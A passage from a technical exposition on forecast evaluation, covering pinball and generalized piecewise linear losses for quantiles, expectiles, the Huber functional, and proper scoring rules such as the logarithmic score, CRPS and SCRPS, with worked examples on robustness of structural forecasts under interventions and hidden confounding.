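The weather forecaster has the lower expected squared error, equal to the variance of $V$. The other forecaster does better under the exponential loss, which puts heavy weight on high values, because only that forecaster knows when to expect them.

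Suppose a buyer with the same costs as in the previous section stocks up whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold $s$. The weather forecast leads to cheaper decisions for $s$ between $-1$ and 0.575, and the calendar forecast for $s$ between 0.575 and 2.7. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the loss puts on each range of thresholds. A Murphy diagram plots the average cost against the threshold. One forecast beats another under every Bregman loss only if its curve is never higher than the other's.

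Patton recommends telling forecasters which specific loss will apply, because infinitely many losses are consistent for the mean. He illustrates the point with survey forecasts of US inflation. An evaluator who does not want to choose one loss can compare forecasts under many. Barendse and Patton (2020), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, develop tests that cover a family of losses at once, including the family behind the Murphy diagram. The tests work well in simulations with realistic sample sizes. *Robust Forecast Comparison* (2016) uses the entire distribution of forecast errors to test whether one forecast is superior under a broad class of losses, or under all convex losses in that class.

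## Quantile forecasts and the asymmetric piecewise linear loss

Many decisions call for a value that the outcome will probably stay below, and the mean does not supply one. Suppose a shop loses 9 euros for every unit of demand it cannot meet and 1 euro for every unit left over. If it stocks $t$ units and demand is $y$, it loses $9(y-t)$ when demand exceeds the stock and $t-y$ otherwise. The best stock turns out to be the 0.9-quantile of demand. Dividing these costs by 10 gives the pinball loss at level 0.9. For any level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the pinball loss is

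$$L_\alpha(t,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-t) & \text{if } y > t, \\ (1-\alpha)(t-y) & \text{if } y \le t. \end{cases}$$

It has error form, and at $\alpha = 1/2$ it is half the absolute error.

Raising the forecast from $t$ by a small amount $\delta$ saves $\alpha\delta$ on every outcome above $t$ and costs $(1-\alpha)\delta$ on the rest. With $F(t) = P(Y \le t)$, the expected loss therefore changes at the rate

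$$(1-\alpha)F(t) - \alpha\,(1 - F(t)) = F(t) - \alpha.$$

As the forecast increases, the expected asymmetric piecewise linear loss falls while the probability that the outcome $Y$ is at or below the forecast is less than $\alpha$, and rises once that probability exceeds $\alpha$. The best forecast is therefore the $\alpha$-quantile, provided that $Y$ has a finite mean, which keeps the expected loss finite.

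### When the quantile is not unique

If $F$ is flat at height $\alpha$, the expected loss is constant along the flat stretch, and every point on it is an $\alpha$-quantile. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that the quantile has several values only when $F$ equals $\alpha$ at more than one point. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, gives the typical cause as a distribution with two separate humps and no probability between them.

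Suppose the noise has such a gap, and its $\alpha$-quantiles run from $q^-$ to $q^+$. Any curve that stays between $\mu^* + q^-$ and $\mu^* + q^+$ then has the smallest possible pinball risk under every do-intervention, even if it wanders up and down inside the band. Confounded interventions rule out the wandering curves. The risk of a forecast $\mu^*(X) + \delta(X)$ inside the band is the minimum risk plus

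$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\delta(X),\, \mathbf{1}\{e \le q^-\}\big),$$

which is positive if an intervention gives inputs with a high $\delta$ to cases with low noise.

For example, suppose the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the training inputs reveal its sign, and $\alpha = 1/2$. A forecast lies 0.5 above $\mu^*$ at one input and 0.5 below it at another. An intervention can send the cases with noise $-1$ to the first input and those with noise $+1$ to the second. Every error then has size 1.5, and the pinball risk is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for $\mu^*$. The curves $\mu^* + c$, with $c$ between $q^-$ and $q^+$ inclusive, are still tied for the smallest worst-case risk. Henzi and colleagues avoid the tie by requiring the noise to have a unique $\alpha$-quantile when they apply Proposition 1 to quantiles.

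### Parallel curves with constant risk

Let $\mu^*$ again be the structural function for noise with mean zero, and let $q_\alpha$ be the $\alpha$-quantile of the noise. By the offset result, the robust forecast under the pinball loss is $\mu^* + q_\alpha$, so forecasts at different levels differ only by a constant. In the running example, they are the lines $x + q_\alpha$, with $q_{0.5} = 0$ and $q_{0.9} = 1.28$.

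An outcome lies at or below $\mu^*(X) + q_\alpha$ exactly when $e \le q_\alpha$, which happens with probability $\alpha$ under every intervention, confounded or not. In the running example, the band between the 0.05 and 0.95 curves is 3.29 wide everywhere and contains 90% of the outcomes however the inputs shift.

The constant risk has a simple form. At $t = q_\alpha$ the terms that involve $t$ cancel from the expected loss, because $P(e \le q_\alpha) = \alpha$, and for noise with a continuous distribution this leaves

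$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[e] - \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\mathbf{1}\{e \le q_\alpha\}\big] = \alpha(1-\alpha)\big(\mathbb{E}[e \mid e > q_\alpha] - \mathbb{E}[e \mid e \le q_\alpha]\big).$$

Insurers call the two averages on the right the upper and lower expected shortfall. No loss elicits an expected shortfall alone, so Fissler and colleagues use this link between minimal pinball risk and expected shortfall to construct losses that elicit a quantile and both shortfalls together.

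For standard normal noise, the formula reduces to the normal density at $q_\alpha$, so the risk is 0.399 at the median, 0.1755 at level 0.9 and 0.027 at level 0.99. The risk shrinks towards the extremes because the loss gives most errors little weight there, so a smaller pinball risk at a higher level does not mean a better forecast.

The conditional 0.9-quantile in the training data of the running example is $1.8x + 0.77$. Its risk is lower than that of the structural curve until someone intervenes:

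| Forecast | | Training | $do(X=3)$ | $do(X=-3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 1.28$ | Outcomes at or below it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| | Pinball risk | 0.1755 | 0.1755 | 0.1755 |
| $1.8x + 0.77$ | Outcomes at or below it | 90% | 99.9% | 5% |
| | Pinball risk | 0.105 | 0.317 | 1.49 |

A shop that used the second forecast under $do(X=-3)$ would run out 95% of the time.

With hidden confounding, 90% of outcomes lie below the structural curve only on average over all cases. Among training cases with $X = 2$, outcomes average 3.6, and only 30% lie below the structural forecast of 3.28. Among cases with $X = -2$, practically all lie below the structural forecast for that value of $X$.

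Forecasters who fit a separate curve for each quantile level may find that the curves cross, so that the predicted 0.9-quantile lies below the predicted 0.8-quantile for some inputs. Fissler and colleagues design a neural network that prevents such crossings. If the noise is additive and has the same spread at every input, the quantile curves are parallel and cannot cross, so one curve and a list of offsets describe every level. The curves are no longer parallel when the spread varies with the input.

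### The full class of losses for quantiles

As with the mean, many losses elicit a quantile once we drop the error form. Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000 characterized them. In the version that Gneiting states, a loss that satisfies the three conditions of Savage's theorem is consistent for the $\alpha$-quantile over all distributions with bounded range if and only if

$$L(t,y) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\} - \alpha\big)\big(g(t) - g(y)\big)$$

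for some nondecreasing function $g$. Such a loss is called generalized piecewise linear, because it is the pinball loss after a transformation of both forecast and outcome. If $g$ is strictly increasing, the loss is strictly consistent wherever $g(Y)$ has a finite mean.

Osband's two-point argument gives the formula quickly. Choose outcomes $a < t < b$ and let $Y$ equal $a$ with probability $\alpha$ and $b$ otherwise. Every forecast from $a$ to $b$ is then an $\alpha$-quantile, so a consistent loss has the same expected value for all of them, and its derivative with respect to the forecast must satisfy

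$$\alpha\,L_1(t,a) + (1-\alpha)\,L_1(t,b) = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{L_1(t,a)}{1-\alpha} = -\frac{L_1(t,b)}{\alpha}.$$

Each side of the second equation involves only one of the two outcomes, so both equal a number $h(t)$ that depends only on the forecast. Integrating from $y$ to $t$, with $L(y,y) = 0$, gives the formula above with $g' = h$. If $g$ decreased anywhere, the loss would be negative for some forecasts. The loss's derivative in $t$ jumps from $-\alpha h(t)$ to $(1-\alpha)h(t)$ as the forecast rises past the outcome. This jump is the kink at $t = y$ that *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) mentions as a general feature of these losses.

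We can again interpret $g$ in terms of decisions. Suppose someone says yes if the forecast exceeds a threshold $s$ and no otherwise. The penalty is $1-\alpha$ for a wrong yes and $\alpha$ for a wrong no, however far the outcome is from $s$. The loss integrates these penalties over all thresholds with weight $g'(s)$. For the mean, however, the buyer's cost of a wrong decision grew with the distance between the price and the value.

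### Why the pinball loss is unique

Suppose a generalized piecewise linear loss depends only on the error. For forecasts above the outcome, it equals $(1-\alpha)(g(t) - g(y))$, so the difference $g(t) - g(y)$ can depend only on $t - y$. Write $G(d) = g(y+d) - g(y)$ for $d > 0$. Moving up by $d_1$ and then by $d_2$ gives

$$G(d_1 + d_2) = G(d_1) + G(d_2).$$

Hence $G(nd) = n\,G(d)$ for every whole number $n$, so $G(d) = kd$ for some constant $k$ at every fraction $d$. Because $G$ is nondecreasing, the same formula holds for all $d$. So $g$ is a straight line and the loss is $k$ times the pinball loss, which is as special for a quantile as squared error is for the mean. The argument does not assume that $g$ is differentiable.

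### Changing the scale without changing the target

Quantiles differ from the mean when the noise is additive only after a transformation. Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function and suppose that

$$g(Y) \leftarrow m(X) + e.$$

An increasing function keeps outcomes in order, so the $\alpha$-quantile of $g(Y)$ is $g$ applied to the $\alpha$-quantile of $Y$. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-Quantiles Under the Microscope*, call this one of the defining features of quantiles. Under $do(X=x)$, the $\alpha$-quantile of $Y$ is therefore $g^{-1}(m(x) + q_\alpha)$.

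Because $t \ge y$ exactly when $g(t) \ge g(y)$, the generalized piecewise linear loss with this $g$ is the pinball loss between $g(t)$ and $g(y)$, so Proposition 1 applies on the transformed scale. The quantile forecast therefore has constant risk under every intervention and is the unique minimax forecast if the noise has a unique $\alpha$-quantile. The loss still elicits the quantile of $Y$ itself.

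Squared error on a transformed scale also has constant risk in this model, but it changes the target. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that $(g(t) - g(y))^2$ elicits $g^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[g(Y)])$, which they call the $g$-transformed expectation. On the log scale this is the geometric mean.

The multiplicative model of the previous section is $Y = m(X)\,\eta$, where $\eta$ has mean 1 and $\log\eta$ is normal with standard deviation 0.5. Given $X = x$, the 0.9-quantile of $Y$ is $1.675\,m(x)$.

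| Loss | Best forecast | Risk at $m=1$ | Risk at $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, level 0.9 | $1.675\,m$ | 0.117 | 1.17 |
| Pinball on the log scale, level 0.9 | $1.675\,m$ | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Squared error | $m$ | 0.284 | 28.4 |
| Squared error on the log scale | $0.882\,m$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Taking logs stabilizes the risk for both targets. The quantile forecast stays the same, while the forecast from squared error drops 12% below the mean. Multiplying by $e^{0.125} = 1.133$ would correct it, but this factor depends on the noise distribution.

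QLIKE has constant risk for forecasts of the mean under multiplicative noise, but not every scale has such a loss. Suppose $\sqrt{Y} = m(X) + e$, where $e$ has a small variance $s^2$. The variance of $Y$ is then about $4s^2$ times its mean, so the Bregman risk can be constant only if $\phi''(y)$ is proportional to $1/y$. This leaves $y\log(y/t) - y + t$, the case $b=1$ of Patton's family. But if $e = \pm 0.5$ with equal probability, the risk of forecasting the true mean under this loss is 0.460 at $m = 1$ and 0.490 at $m = 2$. No Bregman loss therefore has constant risk for every noise distribution in this model. For quantiles, the choice $g(y) = \sqrt{y}$ makes the risk exactly constant.

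A loss with the wrong $g$ still elicits the quantile. As with the Bregman losses for the mean, the only problem is that its risk is not constant, so the forecaster loses the guarantee against interventions that link the inputs to the noise.

### Heavy tails

Squared error has finite risk only if the noise has finite variance, while the pinball loss needs only a finite mean. For example, Student's $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom has mean zero and infinite variance, so every forecast has infinite risk under squared error, and we cannot rank forecasts by their worst-case risk. The median forecast has a pinball risk of 0.707.

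If the noise has no mean, as with the Cauchy distribution, quantiles still exist but the pinball risk of every forecast is infinite. Forecasts can still be compared by regret, because moving a forecast by $c$ changes the pinball loss by at most $c$, whatever the outcome, so the expected difference in loss between two forecasts is always finite. The curve $\mu^* + q_\alpha$ has zero regret under every do-intervention, and if $q_\alpha$ is unique no other curve does. A generalized piecewise linear loss with a bounded $g$, such as the arctangent, keeps the risk itself finite, but the risk is no longer constant.

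*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasts based on the pinball loss as generally more robust to extreme observations than those based on squared error, because the penalty grows only linearly with the error. Their robustness depends on the quantile level. If 1% of standard normal noise values are replaced by 100, the mean moves from 0 to 1, the median from 0 to 0.013, and the 0.9-quantile from 1.28 to 1.34, but the 0.99-quantile moves from 2.33 to 100.

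High quantiles are also harder to estimate from clean data. In a large sample of normal observations, the sample 0.9-quantile has about 2.9 times the variance of the sample mean, and the sample 0.99-quantile has about 14 times.

### Expectiles

Squaring the errors in the pinball loss gives the asymmetric squared error,

$$\big|\mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\} - \tau\big|\,(y-t)^2,$$

which weights errors by $\tau$ when the outcome exceeds the forecast and by $1-\tau$ otherwise. Setting the derivative of its expected value to zero gives

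$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-t)_+] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[(t-Y)_+],$$

where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The solution $t$ is the $\tau$-expectile, a functional that Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. At $\tau = 1/2$ it is the mean. Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Huber quantile regression networks*, explain it as a quantile with distance in place of frequency. A share $\alpha$ of the probability lies below the $\alpha$-quantile, whereas the outcomes below the $\tau$-expectile contribute a share $\tau$ of its expected distance from the outcome.

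The equation always has exactly one solution, because raising $t$ lowers the left side and raises the right. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, the quantile jumps from 0 to 10 at level 0.6, where every number in between is also a quantile. The expectile rises smoothly from 0 to 10 as $\tau$ increases, and equals 4 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 8.57 at $\tau = 0.9$. Expectiles depend on the size of every outcome, so they are sensitive to the tails, as the mean is. The expectile exists if $Y$ has a finite mean, and its loss has a finite risk if $Y$ has a finite variance.

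Gneiting shows that the losses consistent for the $\tau$-expectile are the Bregman losses multiplied by the weight $|\mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\} - \tau|$. For outcomes above the forecast, the loss is $\tau$ times a Bregman loss, so $\phi$ must again be quadratic for the loss to have the error form. Asymmetric squared error is therefore the only error-form loss for the expectile, up to a constant multiple. By Proposition 1, the forecast is $\mu^*$ plus the $\tau$-expectile of the noise, which is 0.86 for standard normal noise and $\tau = 0.9$.

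A forecaster who knows the shape of the noise can therefore use expectiles to forecast quantiles. The 0.9-quantile of a normal distribution is its 0.966-expectile, whatever its mean and variance. Under normal noise, the pinball loss at level 0.9 and the asymmetric squared error at level 0.966 give the same robust curve, but under other noise shapes they generally give different curves.

### The Huber functional

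The Australian Bureau of Meteorology needed a loss for daily maximum temperatures and, as Taggart reports, had never told its forecasters which functional to forecast. A team there started from what the public seemed to mind. Five errors of 1°C were better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. An error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast was better than errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error contradicts the first preference and squared error the second. The Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C agrees with both:

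| Average loss | Five errors of 1°C | Four perfect forecasts, one error of 4°C | One error of 9°C, one perfect forecast | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Squared error | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Huber, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

Taggart studies a general version with separate thresholds and weights on the two sides. For outcomes above the forecast, the loss is $\alpha$ times a Huber loss with threshold $a$, and for outcomes below it, $1-\alpha$ times a Huber loss with threshold $b$. The best forecast $t$ solves the expectile equation with the distances capped:

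$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{(Y-t)_+,\,a\}\big] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{(t-Y)_+,\,b\}\big].$$

He calls the solution the Huber functional. With equal thresholds, it approaches the $\alpha$-quantile as they shrink to zero and the $\alpha$-expectile as they grow without limit. By Proposition 1, the robust forecast is $\mu^*$ plus the Huber functional of the noise, when that is unique. At level 0.9, the offsets for standard normal noise and for the shifted exponential noise of the earlier sections are:

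| Loss at level 0.9 | Normal noise | Shifted exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 1.282 | 1.303 |
| Huber, both thresholds 0.5 | 1.110 | 1.126 |
| Huber, both thresholds 1 | 0.993 | 1.002 |
| Huber, both thresholds 2 | 0.886 | 0.958 |
| Asymmetric squared error | 0.862 | 1.040 |

With exponential noise, the offset for a threshold of 2 lies outside the range between the expectile and the quantile, which Taggart notes can happen. The exponential distribution has a lower limit, so no outcome falls more than 1.96 below this forecast, and the cap never applies on that side. The cap applies only to the long upper tail, and this lowers the forecast.

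The Huber functional depends on the distribution only between $b$ below its own value and $a$ above it. Like the pinball loss, its loss requires a finite mean. The functional can have several values, but less often than the quantile, and never when the quantile at the same level is unique. For noise of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $\alpha = 1/2$, thresholds of 0.5 narrow the tied range from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and thresholds of 1 or more leave only 0. A forecaster whose noise has two peaks can thus remove the tie in the minimax result by accepting a slightly different functional. Other losses between the pinball loss and the asymmetric squared error raise the absolute error to a power between 1 and 2. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) lists them as $k$th power expectile losses.

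In the symmetric case, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and equal thresholds, Taggart shows that the Huber loss is the only error-form loss for its functional, up to a constant multiple. Other losses elicit the same functional and, as with the mean, can rank forecasters differently. He compared two years of official forecasts of Sydney's daily maximum temperature, issued by the bureau's meteorologists, with those of an automated system. Under the Huber loss with threshold 3, the meteorologists had the lower average loss, and a test that treated the days as independent gave a $p$-value of 0.0007. Under an exponential variant, which puts far more weight on hot days, the automated system had the lower average loss, but the difference could be chance ($p = 0.33$).

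## When the spread of the noise depends on the inputs

Under the additive noise model, an intervention can move the outcome up or down, but it cannot make the outcome easier or harder to predict. In practice it often does both. A new mix of patients may include more people with several illnesses, whose stays in hospital vary widely. The location-scale model allows for this:

$$Y \leftarrow \mu^*(X) + \sigma^*(X)\,e.$$

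The scale function $\sigma^*$ is positive, and $e$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Interventions on $X$ do not change the distribution of $e$, and a hidden confounder may again link $e$ to $X$. If $\sigma^*$ is constant, the model reduces to the additive noise model. If $\sigma^*$ is proportional to $\mu^*$, the noise is multiplicative, which is the case where QLIKE had constant risk.

The error of $\mu^*$ is now $\sigma^*(X)\,e$, so its squared-error risk is

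$$\mathbb{E}_P[\sigma^*(X)^2e^2],$$

which equals $\sigma^*(x)^2$ under $do(X=x)$. The $\alpha$-quantile of the outcome under $do(X=x)$ is $\mu^*(x) + \sigma^*(x)\,q_\alpha$, and its pinball risk is $\sigma^*(x)$ times the pinball risk for $e$ itself. The quantile curves are no longer parallel, because they spread out where $\sigma^*$ is large.

Take the running example with $\sigma^*(x) = \exp(x/2)$ in place of a constant spread:

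| Forecast | Risk | $do(X=-2)$ | $do(X=0)$ | $do(X=2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Squared error | 0.14 | 1 | 7.39 |
| $x + 1.28\exp(x/2)$ | Pinball, level 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.176 | 0.477 |

The risk also depends on how the inputs are paired with the noise values. In the training data, where $X$ and $e$ have correlation 0.8, the squared-error risk of $x$ is 2.70. If an intervention replaces each input with an independent draw from the same distribution, the risk falls to 1.65.

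### What remains of the case for the structural function

Under $do(X=x)$, any function $\mu$ has the squared-error risk

$$\sigma^*(x)^2 + (\mu(x) - \mu^*(x))^2,$$

so $\mu^*$ is still the best forecast at every $x$, and also whenever the inputs are random but independent of the noise.

The minimax criterion is less helpful than before. If $\sigma^*$ is unbounded, as in the example, every forecast has infinite worst-case risk, so the criterion cannot distinguish between them, as with the quartic loss. If $\sigma^*$ has a finite supremum $\bar s$, then $\mu^*$ has worst-case risk $\bar s^2$ over all interventions, confounded or not, and no function has a smaller one. But many other functions can match it under do-interventions, again as with the quartic loss. For example, when $\sigma^*$ ranges from 1 to 2, a forecast that is off by 1.7 where $\sigma^* = 1$ has risk $1 + 1.7^2 = 3.89$ there,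 below the worst case of 4.

Confounding does more damage when the class of interventions is small. With constant spread, one confounding-removing intervention in the class was enough to make $\mu^*$ minimax, because $\mu^*$ had the same risk there as everywhere else. With varying spread, its largest risk may occur under a confounded distribution, where other forecasts do better. Let the class contain just the training distribution of the example and the intervention that redraws the inputs independently:

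| Forecast | Training | Inputs redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2.70 | 1.65 |
| $x + 0.2\,x\exp(x/2)$ | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| $x + 0.8\,x\exp(x/2)$ | 0.59 | 3.76 |

The last forecast is the conditional mean in the training data. The middle one has a much smaller worst-case risk than the structural function, even though the class includes an intervention that removes the confounding.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

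An evaluator who knew $\sigma^*$ could divide each error by $\sigma^*(x)$ before squaring it. The risk of $\mu^*$ would then be 1 under every intervention, and the proof of Proposition 1 would work. Usually the evaluator knows neither the spread nor the mean. If the forecaster supplies the spread, she can make the scaled error as small as she likes by reporting an enormous one, so the evaluator must also penalize wide forecasts. Once the forecast includes a spread, the evaluator can naturally ask for the whole distribution of the outcome.

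A scoring rule $S(G,y)$ is the penalty for forecasting the distribution $G$ when $y$ occurs. It is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}[S(F,Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}[S(G,Y)]$$

for all distributions $F$ and $G$ in the class under study, and strictly proper if equality holds only for $G = F$. A forecaster who believes $F$ then does best by reporting $F$. (Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards and reverse the inequality.) As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put it, these rules play the role for conditional distributions that squared error plays for the conditional mean. The two most common are the logarithmic score, $-\log g(y)$, where $g$ is the density of $G$, and the continuous ranked probability score,

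$$\mathrm{CRPS}(G,y) = \int \big(G(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz = \mathbb{E}|\eta - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|\eta - \eta'|,$$

where $G(z)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome up to $z$, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are independent draws from $G$. Minimizing the average logarithmic score over a sample is maximum likelihood estimation. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss of the quantiles of $G$ over all levels, and it reduces to absolute error when $G$ puts all its probability on one point.

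### Why no strictly proper score has constant risk

The counterpart of the structural function is the interventional distribution $\pi^*_x$, the distribution of $Y$ under $do(X=x)$. In the location-scale model, this is the distribution of $\mu^*(x) + \sigma^*(x)\,e$. Henzi and colleagues show that if $\pi^*$ has constant risk over all interventions under a strictly proper score, it is minimax under that score. The proof is the same as for point forecasts, with strict propriety in place of strict consistency. Their Theorem 3 shows that in some cases $\pi^*$ does not have constant risk under any strictly proper score.

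The theorem concerns a model with two inputs, one for the location and one for the spread:

$$Y \leftarrow \mu^*(X_1) + \sigma^*(X_2)\,e.$$

It assumes that

- $e$ has a standard normal distribution, whether or not it depends on the inputs;
- $\mu^*$ takes every real value and $\sigma^*$ takes every positive value;
- the class of interventions contains $do(X = (x_1,x_2))$ for every pair of values.

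Then no strictly proper scoring rule gives $\pi^*$ the same risk throughout the class.

To prove this, suppose some strictly proper score did. We can subtract a constant from the score to make the common risk 0. The do-interventions produce every normal distribution, so each normal distribution must have expected score 0 when the outcome follows it.

Suppose we draw $Z$ from $N(0,1)$ and then draw the outcome $V$ from $N(Z,1)$. Overall, $V$ has the distribution $N(0,2)$, so the forecast $N(0,2)$ should have expected score 0. Given $Z$, however, $V$ follows $N(Z,1)$. The forecast $N(Z,1)$ then has expected score 0, so by strict propriety the forecast $N(0,2)$ has a positive expected score. Its expected score is therefore still positive after averaging over $Z$, which is a contradiction.

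The proof works because the expected score of the true distribution, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the entropy of the score, is strictly concave when the score is strictly proper. If an outcome comes from one of several different distributions and the forecaster doesn't know which, even the best forecast has a higher expected score than the average of the separate distributions' entropies. The entropy therefore cannot be constant on a set that contains a mixture of its own different members, such as the set of normal distributions.

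The proof uses much less than the theorem assumes. It needs only two values of the spread, because $N(0,s_2^2)$ is a mixture of the distributions $N(z,s_1^2)$ whenever $s_1 < s_2$. It also uses only do-interventions, so confounding does not cause the obstacle.

### How the scores grow with the spread

If constant risk under all interventions is impossible, we can still ask how the risk of $\pi^*$ varies under particular scores. Write $Q$ for the distribution of $e$ and $q$ for its density. The density of the outcome at $y = \mu^*(x) + \sigma^*(x)\,e$ is $q(e)/\sigma^*(x)$, so the logarithmic score is

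$$-\log q(e) + \log\sigma^*(x).$$

The CRPS is built from distances, and stretching the distribution multiplies every distance by $\sigma^*(x)$. The CRPS of $\pi^*_x$ is therefore $\sigma^*(x)\,\mathrm{CRPS}(Q,e)$.

Henzi and colleagues derive such formulas for six scores. Besides these two, they include a scaled version of the CRPS, called SCRPS, from Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*:

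$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(G,y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|\eta - y|}{\mathbb{E}|\eta - \eta'|} + \tfrac12\log\mathbb{E}|\eta - \eta'|.$$

The ratio does not change when the outcome and the forecast are both stretched, and the second term goes up by $\tfrac12\log\sigma^*(x)$. The remaining three scores use the forecast density. The quadratic score is $-2g(y) + \int g^2$, the pseudospherical score divides a power of the density by a norm, and the Hyvärinen score uses the density's derivatives. For standard normal $e$, the expected scores of the true distribution are:

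| Score | Effect of the spread $\sigma$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | adds $\log\sigma$ | $-0.88$ | 1.42 | 3.72 |
| SCRPS | adds $\tfrac12\log\sigma$ | $-0.09$ | 1.06 | 2.21 |
| CRPS | multiplies by $\sigma$ | 0.056 | 0.564 | 5.64 |
| Pseudospherical ($\alpha = 2$) | multiplies by $\sigma^{-1/2}$ | $-1.68$ | $-0.53$ | $-0.17$ |
| Quadratic | multiplies by $\sigma^{-1}$ | $-2.82$ | $-0.28$ | $-0.03$ |
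| Hyvärinen | multiplies by $\sigma^{-2}$ | $-100$ | $-1$ | $-0.01$ |

The difference between adding and multiplying matters most under confounding. The risk of $\pi^*$ under the logarithmic score is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(e)] + \mathbb{E}_P[\log\sigma^*(X)].$$

Interventions do not change the first term, and the second involves only the inputs. Under the CRPS, the risk is $\mathbb{E}_P[\sigma^*(X)\,\mathrm{CRPS}(Q,e)]$, which depends on how the inputs and the noise vary together. One would generally have to know the confounding mechanism to work out which interventions leave this risk unchanged.

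Bolin and Wallin arrived at the same distinction from a practical problem with average scores. Suppose two outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 0.1 and 1. Model A doubles the first standard deviation and gets the second right. Model B gets the first right and sets the second to 1.5. The errors add 0.009 to the expected CRPS of model A and 0.028 to that of model B, so model A scores better, because the CRPS gives little weight to a large relative error in an outcome that hardly varies. Under the logarithmic score, the errors add 0.318 for model A and 0.128 for model B, so model B scores better.

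Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured in units of the true spread $\sigma$, gets the same penalty whatever $\sigma$ is. The logarithmic score and SCRPS have this property. For the CRPS and absolute error the penalty is proportional to $\sigma$, and for squared error to $\sigma^2$. Bolin and Wallin also simulated 500 series of 600 observations each with changing volatility, in which the outcome is a normal shock times $\exp(X_t)$. The correct model scored better than one with the wrong spread considerably more often under the logarithmic score and SCRPS than under the CRPS.

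They also explain that a score that ignored the spread completely could not favour a precise forecast over a vague one, because it would disregard how concentrated the forecast distribution is. Weather forecasters often divide the average score by that of a reference forecast to make easy and hard cases comparable, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper, even when the original score is proper.

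Scale invariance is not always desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting disease cases in counties of different sizes, where an evaluator may want errors in large counties to count for more. The logarithmic score is also sensitive to outliers. For a normal forecast, its penalty grows with the square of the error, so one outlier can decide a comparison, whereas the SCRPS penalty grows linearly.

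### Interventions that keep the risk constant

Under the logarithmic score and SCRPS, $\pi^*$ has constant risk over any class of interventions that leave the average of $\log\sigma^*(X)$ unchanged. The condition is simple for a popular form of the scale function,

$$\sigma^*(x) = \exp(\gamma^\top x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a vector with one coefficient per input. Then $\log\sigma^*(X) = \gamma^\top X$, and its average depends only on the mean of the inputs. Henzi and colleagues conclude that the risk is constant over all interventions $P$ for which

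$$\mathbb{E}_P[X] - \mathbb{E}_{P^o}[X] \perp \gamma,$$

where $P^o$ is the training distribution. An intervention may change the variances of the inputs, their correlations, the shape of their distribution and their dependence on the noise. It may also move their mean, as long as it does so at right angles to $\gamma$. If the mean moves by $d$ in some other direction, the logarithmic risk changes by exactly $\gamma^\top d$, so the evaluator can at least say in advance how much harder the forecasting will become.

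In the one-input example, $\gamma = 1/2$ and the condition is that the mean of $X$ stays at 0. The logarithmic risk is 1.42 in training, under $do(X=0)$, and under the intervention that triples every input. The squared-error risk of the structural function is 2.70 in training, 1 under $do(X=0)$, and 608 when every input is tripled.

Constant risk alone does not identify $\pi^*$, just as it did not identify the structural function. A forecast with the correct $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ but the wrong distribution for $e$ also has constant, though higher, logarithmic risk. As with point forecasts under constant spread, $\pi^*$ is minimax if the class contains at least one intervention that removes confounding, such as a redraw from the training distribution.

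Henzi and colleagues also consider the harder case where every available intervention is confounded. They assume that the inputs and the noise are jointly normal, $\mu^*$ is linear, and each intervention multiplies the inputs by a matrix. With one input, two interventions are enough if one of them reverses the sign of the input. A forecast with the wrong slope can beat $\pi^*$ only by exploiting the correlation between input and noise, and after the reversal the same correlation makes that forecast worse than $\pi^*$. With $d$ inputs, they need $d+1$ interventions that vary the confounding sufficiently.

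These guarantees allow the link between inputs and noise to change. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) instead assumes, for a linear model with additive noise, that the covariance between inputs and noise is the same in the new setting as in training, and that the forecaster has seen the new inputs but not the outcomes. The best forecast is then the structural function plus the mean of the noise given the inputs. In the original running example, if the new inputs have variance 4 and the covariance is still 0.8, this gives the line $1.2x$, the same slope as for a shift of known variance 3.

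### An example with two inputs

Henzi and colleagues illustrate their results with the model

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \exp(X_2)\,e,$$

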